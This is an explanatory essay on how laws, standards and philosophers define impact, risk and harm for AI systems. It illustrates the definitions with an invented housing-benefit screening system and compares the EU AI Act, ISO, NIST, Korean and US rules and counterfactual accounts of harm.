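# Measuring impact, risk and harm for AI systems: why the terms resist common definitions

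## What the three words refer to and why people measure them

Organisations that build or use AI systems increasingly have to estimate how those systems affect people. Some governments require these estimates by law, standards bodies publish procedures for making them, and researchers, companies and charities offer their own tools. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. The estimates are usually said to measure impact, risk or harm.

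The three words overlap in everyday speech but refer to different things in assessment, though the distinctions vary between tools and between official definitions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of assessment methods, describes the broad pattern. "Impact" covers a system's possible outcomes, good or bad, "risk" covers only the possible bad ones, and "harm" refers to bad outcomes that have occurred. The institute also found that people sometimes swap the terms when they name and discuss their methods, and that the field has no standard process or common vocabulary.

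### An invented housing-benefit case

In an invented example, a city uses an AI system to screen claims for housing benefit, a public payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The system replaced a team of clerks. Both make mistakes, but this example considers only refusals of people who have a right to the money.

| Invented case | People a year |
|---|---|
| Claimants the system screens | 100,000 |
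| Claimants the system wrongly refuses | 2,000 |
| Of these 2,000, claimants who later receive full payment | 1,960 |
| Of these 2,000, claimants who lose their homes first | 40 |
| Of these 2,000, claimants the clerks would also have refused | 500 |
| Claimants the clerks wrongly refused before the system arrived | 3,000 |

Real benefit systems have failed in related ways. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home-care hours for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

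The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports on harm involving AI, lists a British algorithm that wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for investigation over housing benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions had justified the rollout with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. The algorithm performed far worse in use, and Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) put the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million. The department is now testing an AI model that picks claims for Universal Credit, another state benefit, for review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The British systems choose whom to check, while the invented one refuses people outright and so can cause harm in fewer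 steps.

### From a system to a harm

Most tools assume a chain of cause and effect that starts with a system in a setting. Golpayegani and colleagues built a formal vocabulary for AI risks in which the description of a system includes its sector, purpose, place of use, users and the people it affects. The setting matters because the same software can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without first specifying the conditions in which it will operate.

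A hazard is something that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. In the city's case, it might be a model that treats irregular pay slips as a sign of fraud. The flaw could remain in the software for months without hurting anyone. The event occurs when a cleaner with irregular shifts applies and the system refuses the claim. The harm is the damage that follows, such as missed rent, debt and perhaps eviction.

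Wider impacts follow from this. Homeless shelters fill up, and neighbours who hear the story may decide not to apply. If the system also shortens the wait for everyone else, that is a good impact. Golpayegani and colleagues separate a "consequence", the direct outcome for somebody's objectives, from an "impact", the consequence's effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. They made this distinction because risk management developed around the objectives of organisations. A manager could record a wrong refusal as a missed accuracy target without considering what it did to the tenant.

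In practice, publications draw these links differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, follows safety engineering in distinguishing a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, combine the two, defining a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Their glossary has no entry for "harm" or "impact". Safety engineers have also traditionally looked for physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. On that view, a late benefit payment would hardly count as harm until it made somebody ill or homeless.

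How far responsibility extends along the chain is also debatable. Hoffmann counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. The missed payment clearly meets this test. The 40 lost homes are harder to classify, because a landlord's decision, and probably a court's, came between the refusal and the eviction. An assessor who reads "direct" strictly could leave them out, though it seems odd to measure a housing benefit without considering its effect on housing.

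An AI system can work as intended and still do damage because it does not suit its surroundings. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm". Some harms also occur without a specific event that someone could date. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy consumption and the effect of AI companions on human relationships, which rarely show up as individual incidents.

Assessors attach two quantities to the chain, probability (how likely a harm is) and severity (how bad it would be). In most AI work, risk is the combination of the two. Khlaaf illustrates this with a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. The bias is the hazard, and Khlaaf gets a risk by rating its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

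A probability is meaningful only if its outcome and unit are specified. Measured per claim, the city's system wrongly refuses 1 person in 50, which would fall inside Khlaaf's "occasional" band, and causes 1 in 2,500 to lose their home, which would fall below it. Each outcome is close to certain to happen at least once in a year.

Risk and harm also differ in timing. Eviction has already harmed the 40 people who lost their homes, but it is still a risk for next year's claimants. Some researchers deliberately use "harm" for both. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, an overview from the Georgetown research centre where Hoffmann works, counts both actual damage (a harm "event") and potential damage (a harm "issue") as AI harm.

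Others blur the distinction between risk and harm by accident. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. They also point to a paper on large-scale risks of AI that lists security breaches alongside monetary loss. Anyone who adds up such a list counts some damage twice, once as the cause and once as the effect. Pownall and Kanayama worry more that talk of risk lets companies discuss the future and neglect damage already done. They make a slip of their own when they describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves no room for probability.

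### Four jobs for a measurement

People measure impact, risk and harm for several practical purposes, and a number that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

The most common reason for measuring is to sort systems. A government with hundreds of AI projects cannot examine all of them closely, so it needs to know which deserve the most scrutiny, and a ranking is enough for that. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete, assigns each system an impact level. These levels form an ordinal scale, which puts systems in order without showing how far apart they are. The order also depends on who does the assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that in Canada the project team does it, while a process designed for the British health service uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. The institute calls setting priorities a subjective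 activity, and the city's software team and a panel of its tenants could well disagree about where the benefit system belongs.

Whether a duty applies is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the city must carry out an assessment before it switches the system on. Lawmakers can base the answer on the level of harm or on the type of use, such as decisions about public benefits. If they base it on the type of use, nobody has to measure anything. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that conflicting definitions cause real problems here. A definition determines an organisation's obligations, so an organisation working in two jurisdictions has to reconcile two definitions. They are less concerned about rival schemes for classifying harms, since a database can use several at once to answer different questions.

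Incident reporting also starts with deciding whether a single event qualifies. Regulators and researchers then count the incidents, so they need to know what one incident is. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. Nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs, or a model that harms many people, counts as one incident or many. If a single faulty rule caused all the wrong refusals in the city, the tally could be 1 or 2,000. It could also be 40, if only the loss of a home qualifies. The other 1,960 cases would then be near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and only some definitions include those. An assessor who regards months without rent money as a harm would find no near misses among them.

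The gap is just as wide in real records. The British housing-benefit algorithm wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people, but the AI Incident Database lists it as one incident. By October 2025 the database held more than 1,200 incidents, and Hoffmann warns that the number of separate harms is higher because one entry can cover several. The count also depends on how incidents are reported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

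Comparing harms across systems is the most demanding job. A regulator with one inspection team may want to know whether the benefit system does more damage than a hospital's triage software or a chatbot that leaks data, and by how much. To say by how much, the regulator needs to measure damage on a common scale. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to provide such a scale using a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the paths from a system's features to damage in society, then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Because AI has little failure history, they use coarse bands, such as one for each power of ten, instead of exact figures.

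Other researchers use less precise measures. *AI Harmonics* (2025) sets out a way to compare how harms fall on different groups by ranking the harms' severity, without estimating amounts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale with matching examples for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to privacy. The lowest level, "negligible", includes a financial loss under $10,000, minor injuries and a brief local power cut. A few months of withheld rent money would often be less than $10,000 for one household, but the household can still lose its home. The same losses across 2,000 households would easily exceed $10,000 in total. The scale makes different kinds of harm comparable, but the result depends on whether the assessor applies it to a person or to a system.

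Anyone with good estimates of quantity can turn them into a ranking, and can turn a ranking into a yes or a no by adding a cut-off, but nobody can recover the quantities from the ranking. This is a reason to measure quantities wherever possible. However, quantities are also the hardest to get, and a city that only needs to know whether a duty applies has little reason to pay for them.

### What an assessor could say about the city's system

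All of the following descriptions fit the figures in the table.

An assessor who compares yearly totals will report a reduction in error, since wrong refusals fell from 3,000 to 2,000. Someone asking whether residents received what the law entitles them to will report a rights violation, and the clerks' worse record does not justify wrongly refusing a tenant. A risk manager may enter "moderate risk" in the register because a wrong refusal is fairly unlikely for any one claimant and 98% of those wrongly refused eventually get all their money. A housing charity will report 40 irreparable harms, because paying the arrears does not return the homes people lost.

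These assessors could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the city should keep the system. They differ over what counts as damage, what to compare it with, whether later payment makes up for it, and whether many small losses can outweigh a few large ones. The next sections examine the reasons for each description, starting with the definitions in laws and standards.

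## How laws and standards define impact, risk and harm

Assessors can choose from several official definitions of risk or impact, and their choice affects what goes into the assessment. The four texts compared here differ in purpose and legal force.

*Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, is the International Organization for Standardization's guideline for organisations of any kind. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for AI. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is a guide to assessing the impact of AI systems. Its British edition is BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). The EU AI Act is the only one of the four with the force of law.

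| Text | Central definition | Can effects be good? | Whose objectives or interests count | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Yes | The organisation's objectives | None |
| NIST framework | Risk combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences | Yes, though most of the guidance concerns harm | People, organisations, society and the environment | None, but there are examples |
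| EU AI Act, Article 3(2) | Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity | No | Mainly people's health, safety and fundamental rights | None, but the preamble mentions several kinds |
| ISO/IEC 42005, in the BSI edition | An impact assessment is a documented process for considering effects on people and societies | Yes | Individuals, groups and societies | None in its own list of terms, but an annex classifies harms and benefits |

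### What each definition includes

Under ISO 31000, the chance that the city's system clears the backlog early is a risk, and so is the chance that it wrongly refuses claims. ISO wrote the guideline for people who manage risk in organisations, and the objectives in its definition of risk are normally the organisation's own. If the city's only objective is to decide every claim within ten days, a wrong refusal on day three does not affect it. If the city also aims to pay everyone who has a right to the money, all 2,000 wrong refusals affect that objective. The tenants are "stakeholders", a term that includes even people who only believe a decision affects them. But the definition of risk does not mention stakeholders, so the tenants' losses are part of the city's risk only if it adopts an objective that concerns them.

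ISO also describes an effect as a deviation from the expected, which gives an odd result when everyone can foresee the harm. If the city forecasts 2,000 wrong refusals and 2,000 occur, then on a literal reading nothing has deviated, and the refusals are an expected consequence of the plan, not a risk. A risk manager could reply that the outcome should be compared with the objective (no wrong refusals) rather than the forecast, and the guideline does allow for consequences that are certain. The text seems open to either reading.

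ISO 31000 suits a benefit system better than traditional safety engineering does in one respect. Under ISO 31000, an event can be something expected that doesn't happen, so a payment that never arrives counts as an event even if nobody falls ill. The wording may change because, according to the project page for ISO's *Risk management*, a committee is reviewing a draft of the third edition.

NIST's central definition of risk adapts the idea from ISO 31000 that effects can be good or bad, but leaves out objectives. When the effects are bad, risk depends on how large the harm would be and how likely it is. The framework groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations, or larger systems such as supply chains and the natural environment. The city would therefore list its tenants' debts alongside its own loss of reputation. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will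 tolerate.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition leaves out benefits, so under it a shorter queue cannot offset a wrong refusal. The Act does not define harm, but one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, mentions material and immaterial harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. This covers missed rent and probably the anxiety of waiting for payment, but it does not settle whether full repayment cancels the harm. The definition of risk also does not specify whether an assessor should multiply probability and severity, look them up in a grid or combine them in some other way.

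ISO/IEC 42005 covers both good and bad impacts. The organisation that builds or uses the system assesses how it could affect people outside the organisation, whereas ISO 31000 focuses on risks to the organisation's own objectives. BSI's edition of ISO/IEC 42005 explains that an organisation can use what it learns about effects on people in its overall risk assessment.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) lists nine terms, but neither "impact" nor "harm" is among them, although it also imports terms from two other AI standards. It defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies. The word "adverse" is needed because "impact" alone also covers benefits. The draft leaves the definition of "high-risk" to the organisation. Under the draft, a company that assesses only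 its high-risk systems should write down what it means by the term, and it may use a shorter assessment to find them. Two companies could follow this advice and still classify the same system differently.

### The benefit system under the four definitions

The next table applies the definitions to four effects of the city's system. The lawsuit is an extra assumption, but a plausible one after 2,000 wrong refusals.

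| Effect | ISO 31000 | NIST framework | AI Act, Article 3(2) | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant's rent money arrives months late | Counts if it affects one of the city's objectives | Harm to a person | Probably harm | Negative impact |
| A tenant loses a home | Counts if it affects one of the city's objectives | Harm to a person | Harm | Negative impact |
| Other claimants wait less | An opportunity, if speed is an objective | Positive impact | Does not count | Benefit |
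| The city pays to defend a lawsuit | Counts if it affects the budget or another objective | Harm to an organisation | Doubtful | Outside the main scope |

The answers differ most on consequences for the city itself. A consultant using ISO 31000 could fill a risk register with lawsuits, bad press and missed deadlines without mentioning rent, while one using ISO/IEC 42005 would write mainly about the tenants.

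The definitions also differ in whether they include benefits. Under the AI Act's definition, the 2,000 wrong refusals count in full, whatever the system does for the other 98,000 claimants. Under the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42005, an assessor would also record the faster service, and would then have to decide, without guidance from the definitions, whether a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another.

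### Four wordings in EU law

EU laws also differ among themselves. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, found at least four parallel ways of referring to what they regard as very similar concepts:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms.
- The AI Act refers to a "risk of harm" in its rules on which systems are high-risk.
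- The AI Act also refers to an "impact on fundamental rights" in Article 27, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess such impacts, and to an "adverse impact" in Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation.
- The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, refers to "negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights".

Article 27 uses all three terms in one phrase, "risk of harm likely to have an impact". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also mix the terms. An early paragraph pairs harm with health and safety, and adverse impact with fundamental rights, while a later one refers to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

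Malgieri and Santos connect the confusion to two approaches that lawyers and social scientists usually keep apart. In a rights-based approach, the city has either violated a tenant's right or it has not. In a harm-based approach, the assessor estimates how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. A "risk to a right" combines the two, and it isn't obvious what such a risk would consist of. If a tenant receives the full amount after one month, a harm-based assessor might record a small loss, while a rights-based assessor might record a full violation.

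The GDPR shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. One of its recitals links risk to physical, material or non-material damage, which brings in the private-law idea of a loss. The legal scholar Raphaël Gellert, whom Malgieri and Santos cite, instead treats a risk to a right as a risk of breaking the GDPR's own principles. On that reading, an assessor of the city's system would start with how the city handles personal data and would not measure the lost homes. A group of EU data protection authorities took a much broader view and wanted assessors to consider every potential or actual adverse effect, from those on the person concerned to a loss of trust in society.

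Malgieri and Santos call the result "chaos" and argue that, without clear criteria, most of the EU's digital rules that demand such assessments are meaningless. They propose grading interferences with rights by degree. Their conclusion may be too strong as far as the wording goes, since a court could treat the different terms as equivalent. But the wording could matter when people keep a right but stop using it. The neighbours who hear about the refusals and decide not to apply have not been the subject of a decision, or of a violation that anyone could easily prove. "Negative effects for the exercise" of a right describes their situation quite well, and better than "harm" does. That phrase comes from the Digital Services Act, which doesn't apply to the city's system, so it would not help them.

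### High risk as a list of uses

A "high-risk" system is, for the most part, one whose use appears on a list, rather than one that scores high on probability and severity, as Article 3(2) might suggest.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, presents four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Although the levels are ranked, lawmakers decided what belongs in the upper ones by naming uses. The unacceptable level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. A 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent.

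A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or a safety component of one, that must pass a check by an outside body. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The benefit system falls under point 5(a) of the annex. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises this point as covering AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. A recital of the Act mentions housing assistance by name.

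Exemptions aside, the European Commission calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act. Having a clerk approve each decision doesn't take a system off the list, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market or into service, so the classification doesn't depend on the system being in use.

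The figures for the invented case therefore do not affect its classification. The system would be high-risk whether it made 2,000 wrong refusals a year, 20,000 or none. The clerks it replaced made 3,000 a year, but the Act did not apply to them because it regulates AI systems.

Lawmakers judged the risk in advance, for whole types of use. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. This requires comparing harms to some extent, but not measuring any particular system. The Commission can also amend or remove entries and must review the list every year.

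There are good reasons to classify systems by a list of uses. A provider has to know its duties before the system has a record, when any estimate of harm would be largely guesswork and the provider would have a reason to guess low. A list is also easy to apply and should produce the same result in every member state. However, it imposes the same duties on every system with a listed use, whether harmless or dangerous, and may miss dangerous systems whose use isn't listed.

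Classification by purpose also depends heavily on documents, because the intended purpose is the one the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical files. According to the European Commission, if a company markets a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the assistant's intended purpose can include high-risk uses, and excluding them in the terms of service is not enough when the rest of the marketing promotes them. A city that used an assistant with no high-risk purpose to screen benefit claims could itself take on the provider's duties.

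### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use appears in Annex III. The exemption is for systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, which sounds like a call for measurement, but the test is again about what the system does. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
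- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission writes that, beyond these conditions, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a risk of harm. A system that meets one of them may qualify even if some risks remain. The provider judges this itself, but must read the conditions narrowly and ask whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision.

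The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The city's system would not qualify, because refusing claims is much more than a minor task. It is also probably profiling claimants if it treats irregular pay slips as a sign of fraud.

Other designs could be exempt. According to the draft, a tool that shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision could count as preparatory because it does not evaluate the case, but a tool that recommends a decision could not. Software that compares officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones could also be exempt if it proposes no outcomes on live cases and a person properly reviews what it finds. The city could not avoid the rules by dividing its system into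 small modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

A tool's effect on the decision is only a rough guide to its capacity for harm. One of the draft's examples of a procedural task is software that detects incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. Suppose the city used such a tool and it wrongly sent back 2,000 complete claims. Some tenants would fall behind on rent while they worked out what was supposedly missing, and a few might lose their homes, much as in the original case. The provider could have exempted the tool in good faith, because it was meant to check forms, not to judge claims. A regulator might answer that a tool with this error rate does influence outcomes. That would be a sensible reading, but applying it would require measuring the tool's error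 rate, which the test otherwise doesn't require.

This guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Comments were due by 23 July, according to the Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### The revised dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Council and the Parliament adopted on 29 May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the rules now apply as follows:

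| High-risk systems | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as eligibility for benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a provider who follows the EU's official standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest are still under development. The EU thus had a legal definition of risk well before it had agreed technical methods for meeting the related duties.

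A public authority may have even longer to comply. According to the European Commission, the Act generally applies to systems already in service before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the city started using its system before the 2026 cut-off and did not significantly change its design, four more years of claims could pass before the duties applied. At the rate in the example, about 8,000 claims would be wrongly refused and 160 homes lost in that time. Other laws, including the GDPR and the rules on benefits themselves, would still apply. McCann FitzGerald note that the dates have changed but the substantive duties have not.

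### High impact in South Korea and the United States

South Korea and the United States use the term "high-impact" for a similar purpose. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a system is high-impact if it operates in a listed field, such as health care, energy, hiring or government decisions about who qualifies for a public service, and could endanger or significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Operators must consider in advance whether their systems meet this definition and can ask the science ministry to confirm.

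The benefit system clearly operates in a listed field, but whether its effect is significant is a matter of judgement. The loss of 40 homes suggests that it is, though an operator could point out that 98% of the wrongly refused claimants eventually received their money. The Korean definition therefore leaves more room than Annex III to argue about how much harm a system does, but it sets no numerical threshold for significance.

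In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. AI is high-impact under this memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing and government services. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use by documenting why it does not meet the definition.

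In the American definition, an "impact" can be good or bad, because granting a tenant a benefit is as much a legal effect as refusing one. By contrast, the Korean law and Article 27 of the AI Act focus on effects that could hurt people.

The memorandum wouldn't cover the city, which is not a federal agency. A federal agency using the same system would have to presume that the system was high-impact. The agency might try to rebut the presumption by showing that staff decide mainly on other evidence, so the system's output is not a principal basis for their decisions. In the EU, that argument would fail if the system recommended an outcome in each case, even if staff checked every recommendation carefully.

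## Harm compared with what

An assessor who says that a refusal harmed a tenant means that it left the tenant worse off than in some other situation, the baseline. The baseline might be the tenant's life last month, the decision a clerk would have made, or the payment the law promises. The AI Act does not define harm, so the assessor chooses the baseline, and that choice can change the number of people counted as harmed from zero to 2,000.

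Some philosophers have tried to define harm without a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, discuss an account on which harming people means causing them pain, disease, disability or death. They object that a thief who takes half of somebody's lottery winnings does harm, even though being left with the other half is not bad in itself. The account also relies on the word "cause", and the usual way to show that an event caused something is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the event.

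### Four baselines for the benefit system

The simplest baseline is the person's earlier condition. If all the city's claimants are new, a refusal takes away no housing benefit they already had. On this view, each of the 2,000 wrong refusals harms the tenant only if they then fall into debt or lose their home. A tenant whose benefit was wrongly stopped at renewal would count as harmed immediately, despite having the same right to the money as a new claimant.

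Richens and colleagues describe an account of this type, which counts the loss of a basic good as harm. It adds a higher level of harm for when something prevents a person from gaining a good, so it does count the refused claimants as harmed. They object that the account cannot attribute a loss to a cause. If an employer cuts a tenant's hours in March and the system refuses the tenant's claim in April, the tenant is worse off than in February, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss the city caused.

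Another baseline is what would have happened without the system. The clerks would also have refused 500 of the 2,000 people the system wrongly refuses, so the system harms the other 1,500. If the clerks would still make 3,000 wrong refusals a year, the system also spares 2,500 people they would have refused. An assessor who compares only yearly totals sees 1,000 fewer wrong refusals and may report no harm. This baseline can also change. In a few years the clerks will have found other jobs, and without the system the office may realistically pay nobody. Compared with that, the system harms none of the people it refuses, whatever its error rate.

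A stricter assessor would compare the outcome with the best available alternative. If the city could have had a clerk check every refusal, and this would have corrected all but 300 of the 2,000 errors, then 1,700 people are worse off than they needed to be. The result depends on which options count as available. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and argues that the car prevented something worse. Bob adds a third option, a warning, which he believes would have let him avoid both collisions.

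Finally, an assessor can compare the outcome with what the person was entitled to. By that measure the system harmed all 2,000. This baseline works only where a rule settles what people are due, as benefit law does. It doesn't work for film recommendations, because nobody has a comparable right to a good one.

| Baseline | Comparison | People harmed by wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier condition | No benefit before the claim | None by the refusal itself |
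| Without the system, in total | The clerks' 3,000 wrong refusals | None on balance |
| Without the system, person by person | The clerks' decision on each claim | 1,500, with 2,500 spared |
| Best available alternative | A clerk checks every refusal | 1,700, on the assumption above |
| Entitlement | Full payment on time | 2,000 |

The answer also depends on which event the assessor examines. An assessor examining the city's decision to replace its clerks would naturally compare the software with the clerks. An assessor examining the refusal of one claim would naturally compare it with approval of that claim, and by that comparison all 2,000 refusals count as harm. A council choosing between clerks and software needs the first comparison, made person by person, but a tenant's lawyer only has to show what approval would have meant for one client.

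### Philosophical accounts and their difficulties

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* quotes Feinberg as saying that one person wrongs another by violating the other's right through conduct that has no justification or excuse. All 2,000 claimants suffered a setback, and all had a right to the money. Whether the city wronged them depends on whether it had an excuse. It might have one for an error that nobody could foresee, but hardly for the same error after months of complaints about irregular pay slips. On this definition, two tenants could suffer identical losses and only one of them be harmed.

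The counterfactual comparative account defines harm without reference to wrongdoing. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states that, on this account, an event is overall harmful for someone if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest such world is the one most similar to the real world. If the event is the decision to introduce the system, that is presumably the world in which the clerks continued their work.

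One difficulty for this account is preemption, where one cause of damage acts before another that would have done the same. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. A similar problem arises for the 500 claimants whom the clerks would also have refused. The system's refusal left them without rent money, but the account implies that it harmed none of them.

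A common reply is to look at how the damage came about. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead when it arrived, and then ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death. For the 500, an assessor would hold fixed the fact that no clerk refused them. Richens and colleagues get the same result by measuring harm along a chosen causal path. They treat the choice of path as part of the question, because sometimes the overall effect is what matters. For example, someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture directly causes a death but leaves him no worse off overall.

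The account also has trouble separating harm from a failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept. The usual reply appeals again to expectations or duties. Richens and colleagues point out that a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for does harm the customer. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about a diner who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects tips. Withholding housing benefit resembles withholding the prepaid clubs, while withholding a voluntary Christmas bonus from the city would be closer to Batman's decision to keep his clubs.

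Bradley thought these two problems very serious. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he proposed seven requirements for a theory of harm. Rabenberg, in *Harm* (2015), regards five of them as unobjectionable, including the requirement that a theory fit the clear cases. According to de Villiers-Botha, in *Harm* (2017), Bradley found the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but still considered it fatally flawed. Beckers and colleagues quote Bradley's conclusion that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

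The city could follow this advice by reporting the number of missed payments, the length of the delays and the number of lost homes without using the word "harm". A lawmaker would find it harder to avoid the word, because somebody has to decide which of these effects trigger a legal duty.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that acts are only better or worse than particular alternatives, so that strictly speaking no act simply harms. Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against this view in *Some Acts Really Harm*. Norcross's position is attractive to an assessor in practice, because "worse than checked refusals and better than the clerks" is more informative than "harmful". The wider debate continues. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) addresses Bradley's doubts, and *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes a rival to both the counterfactual account and causal accounts.

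### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. It compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which the assessor chooses:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action is ā, and y′ is an outcome it might have produced. U measures how good a situation is for the person affected. For each possible y′, the formula multiplies how much better off the person would have been by the probability of y′ given everything known about the case. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so the chance that the person would have been worse off does not offset the chance that they would have been better off.

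The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but they write that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has a harm of 0, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

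In the housing case, let U be 1 for a claimant who receives the money and 0 for one who does not, and take the clerks' decisions as the default. The harm is 1 for each of the 1,500 people whom the clerks would have paid, and 0 for the other 500. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Here, 2,500 minus 1,500 gives the improvement of 1,000.

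Splitting the total this way lets a decision-maker give harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues require the benefit to exceed (1 + λ) times the harm, where λ is the extra weight. The city's system passes only if λ is below two-thirds. A council that gives each new wrong refusal twice the weight of a prevented one (λ = 1) would therefore keep the clerks.

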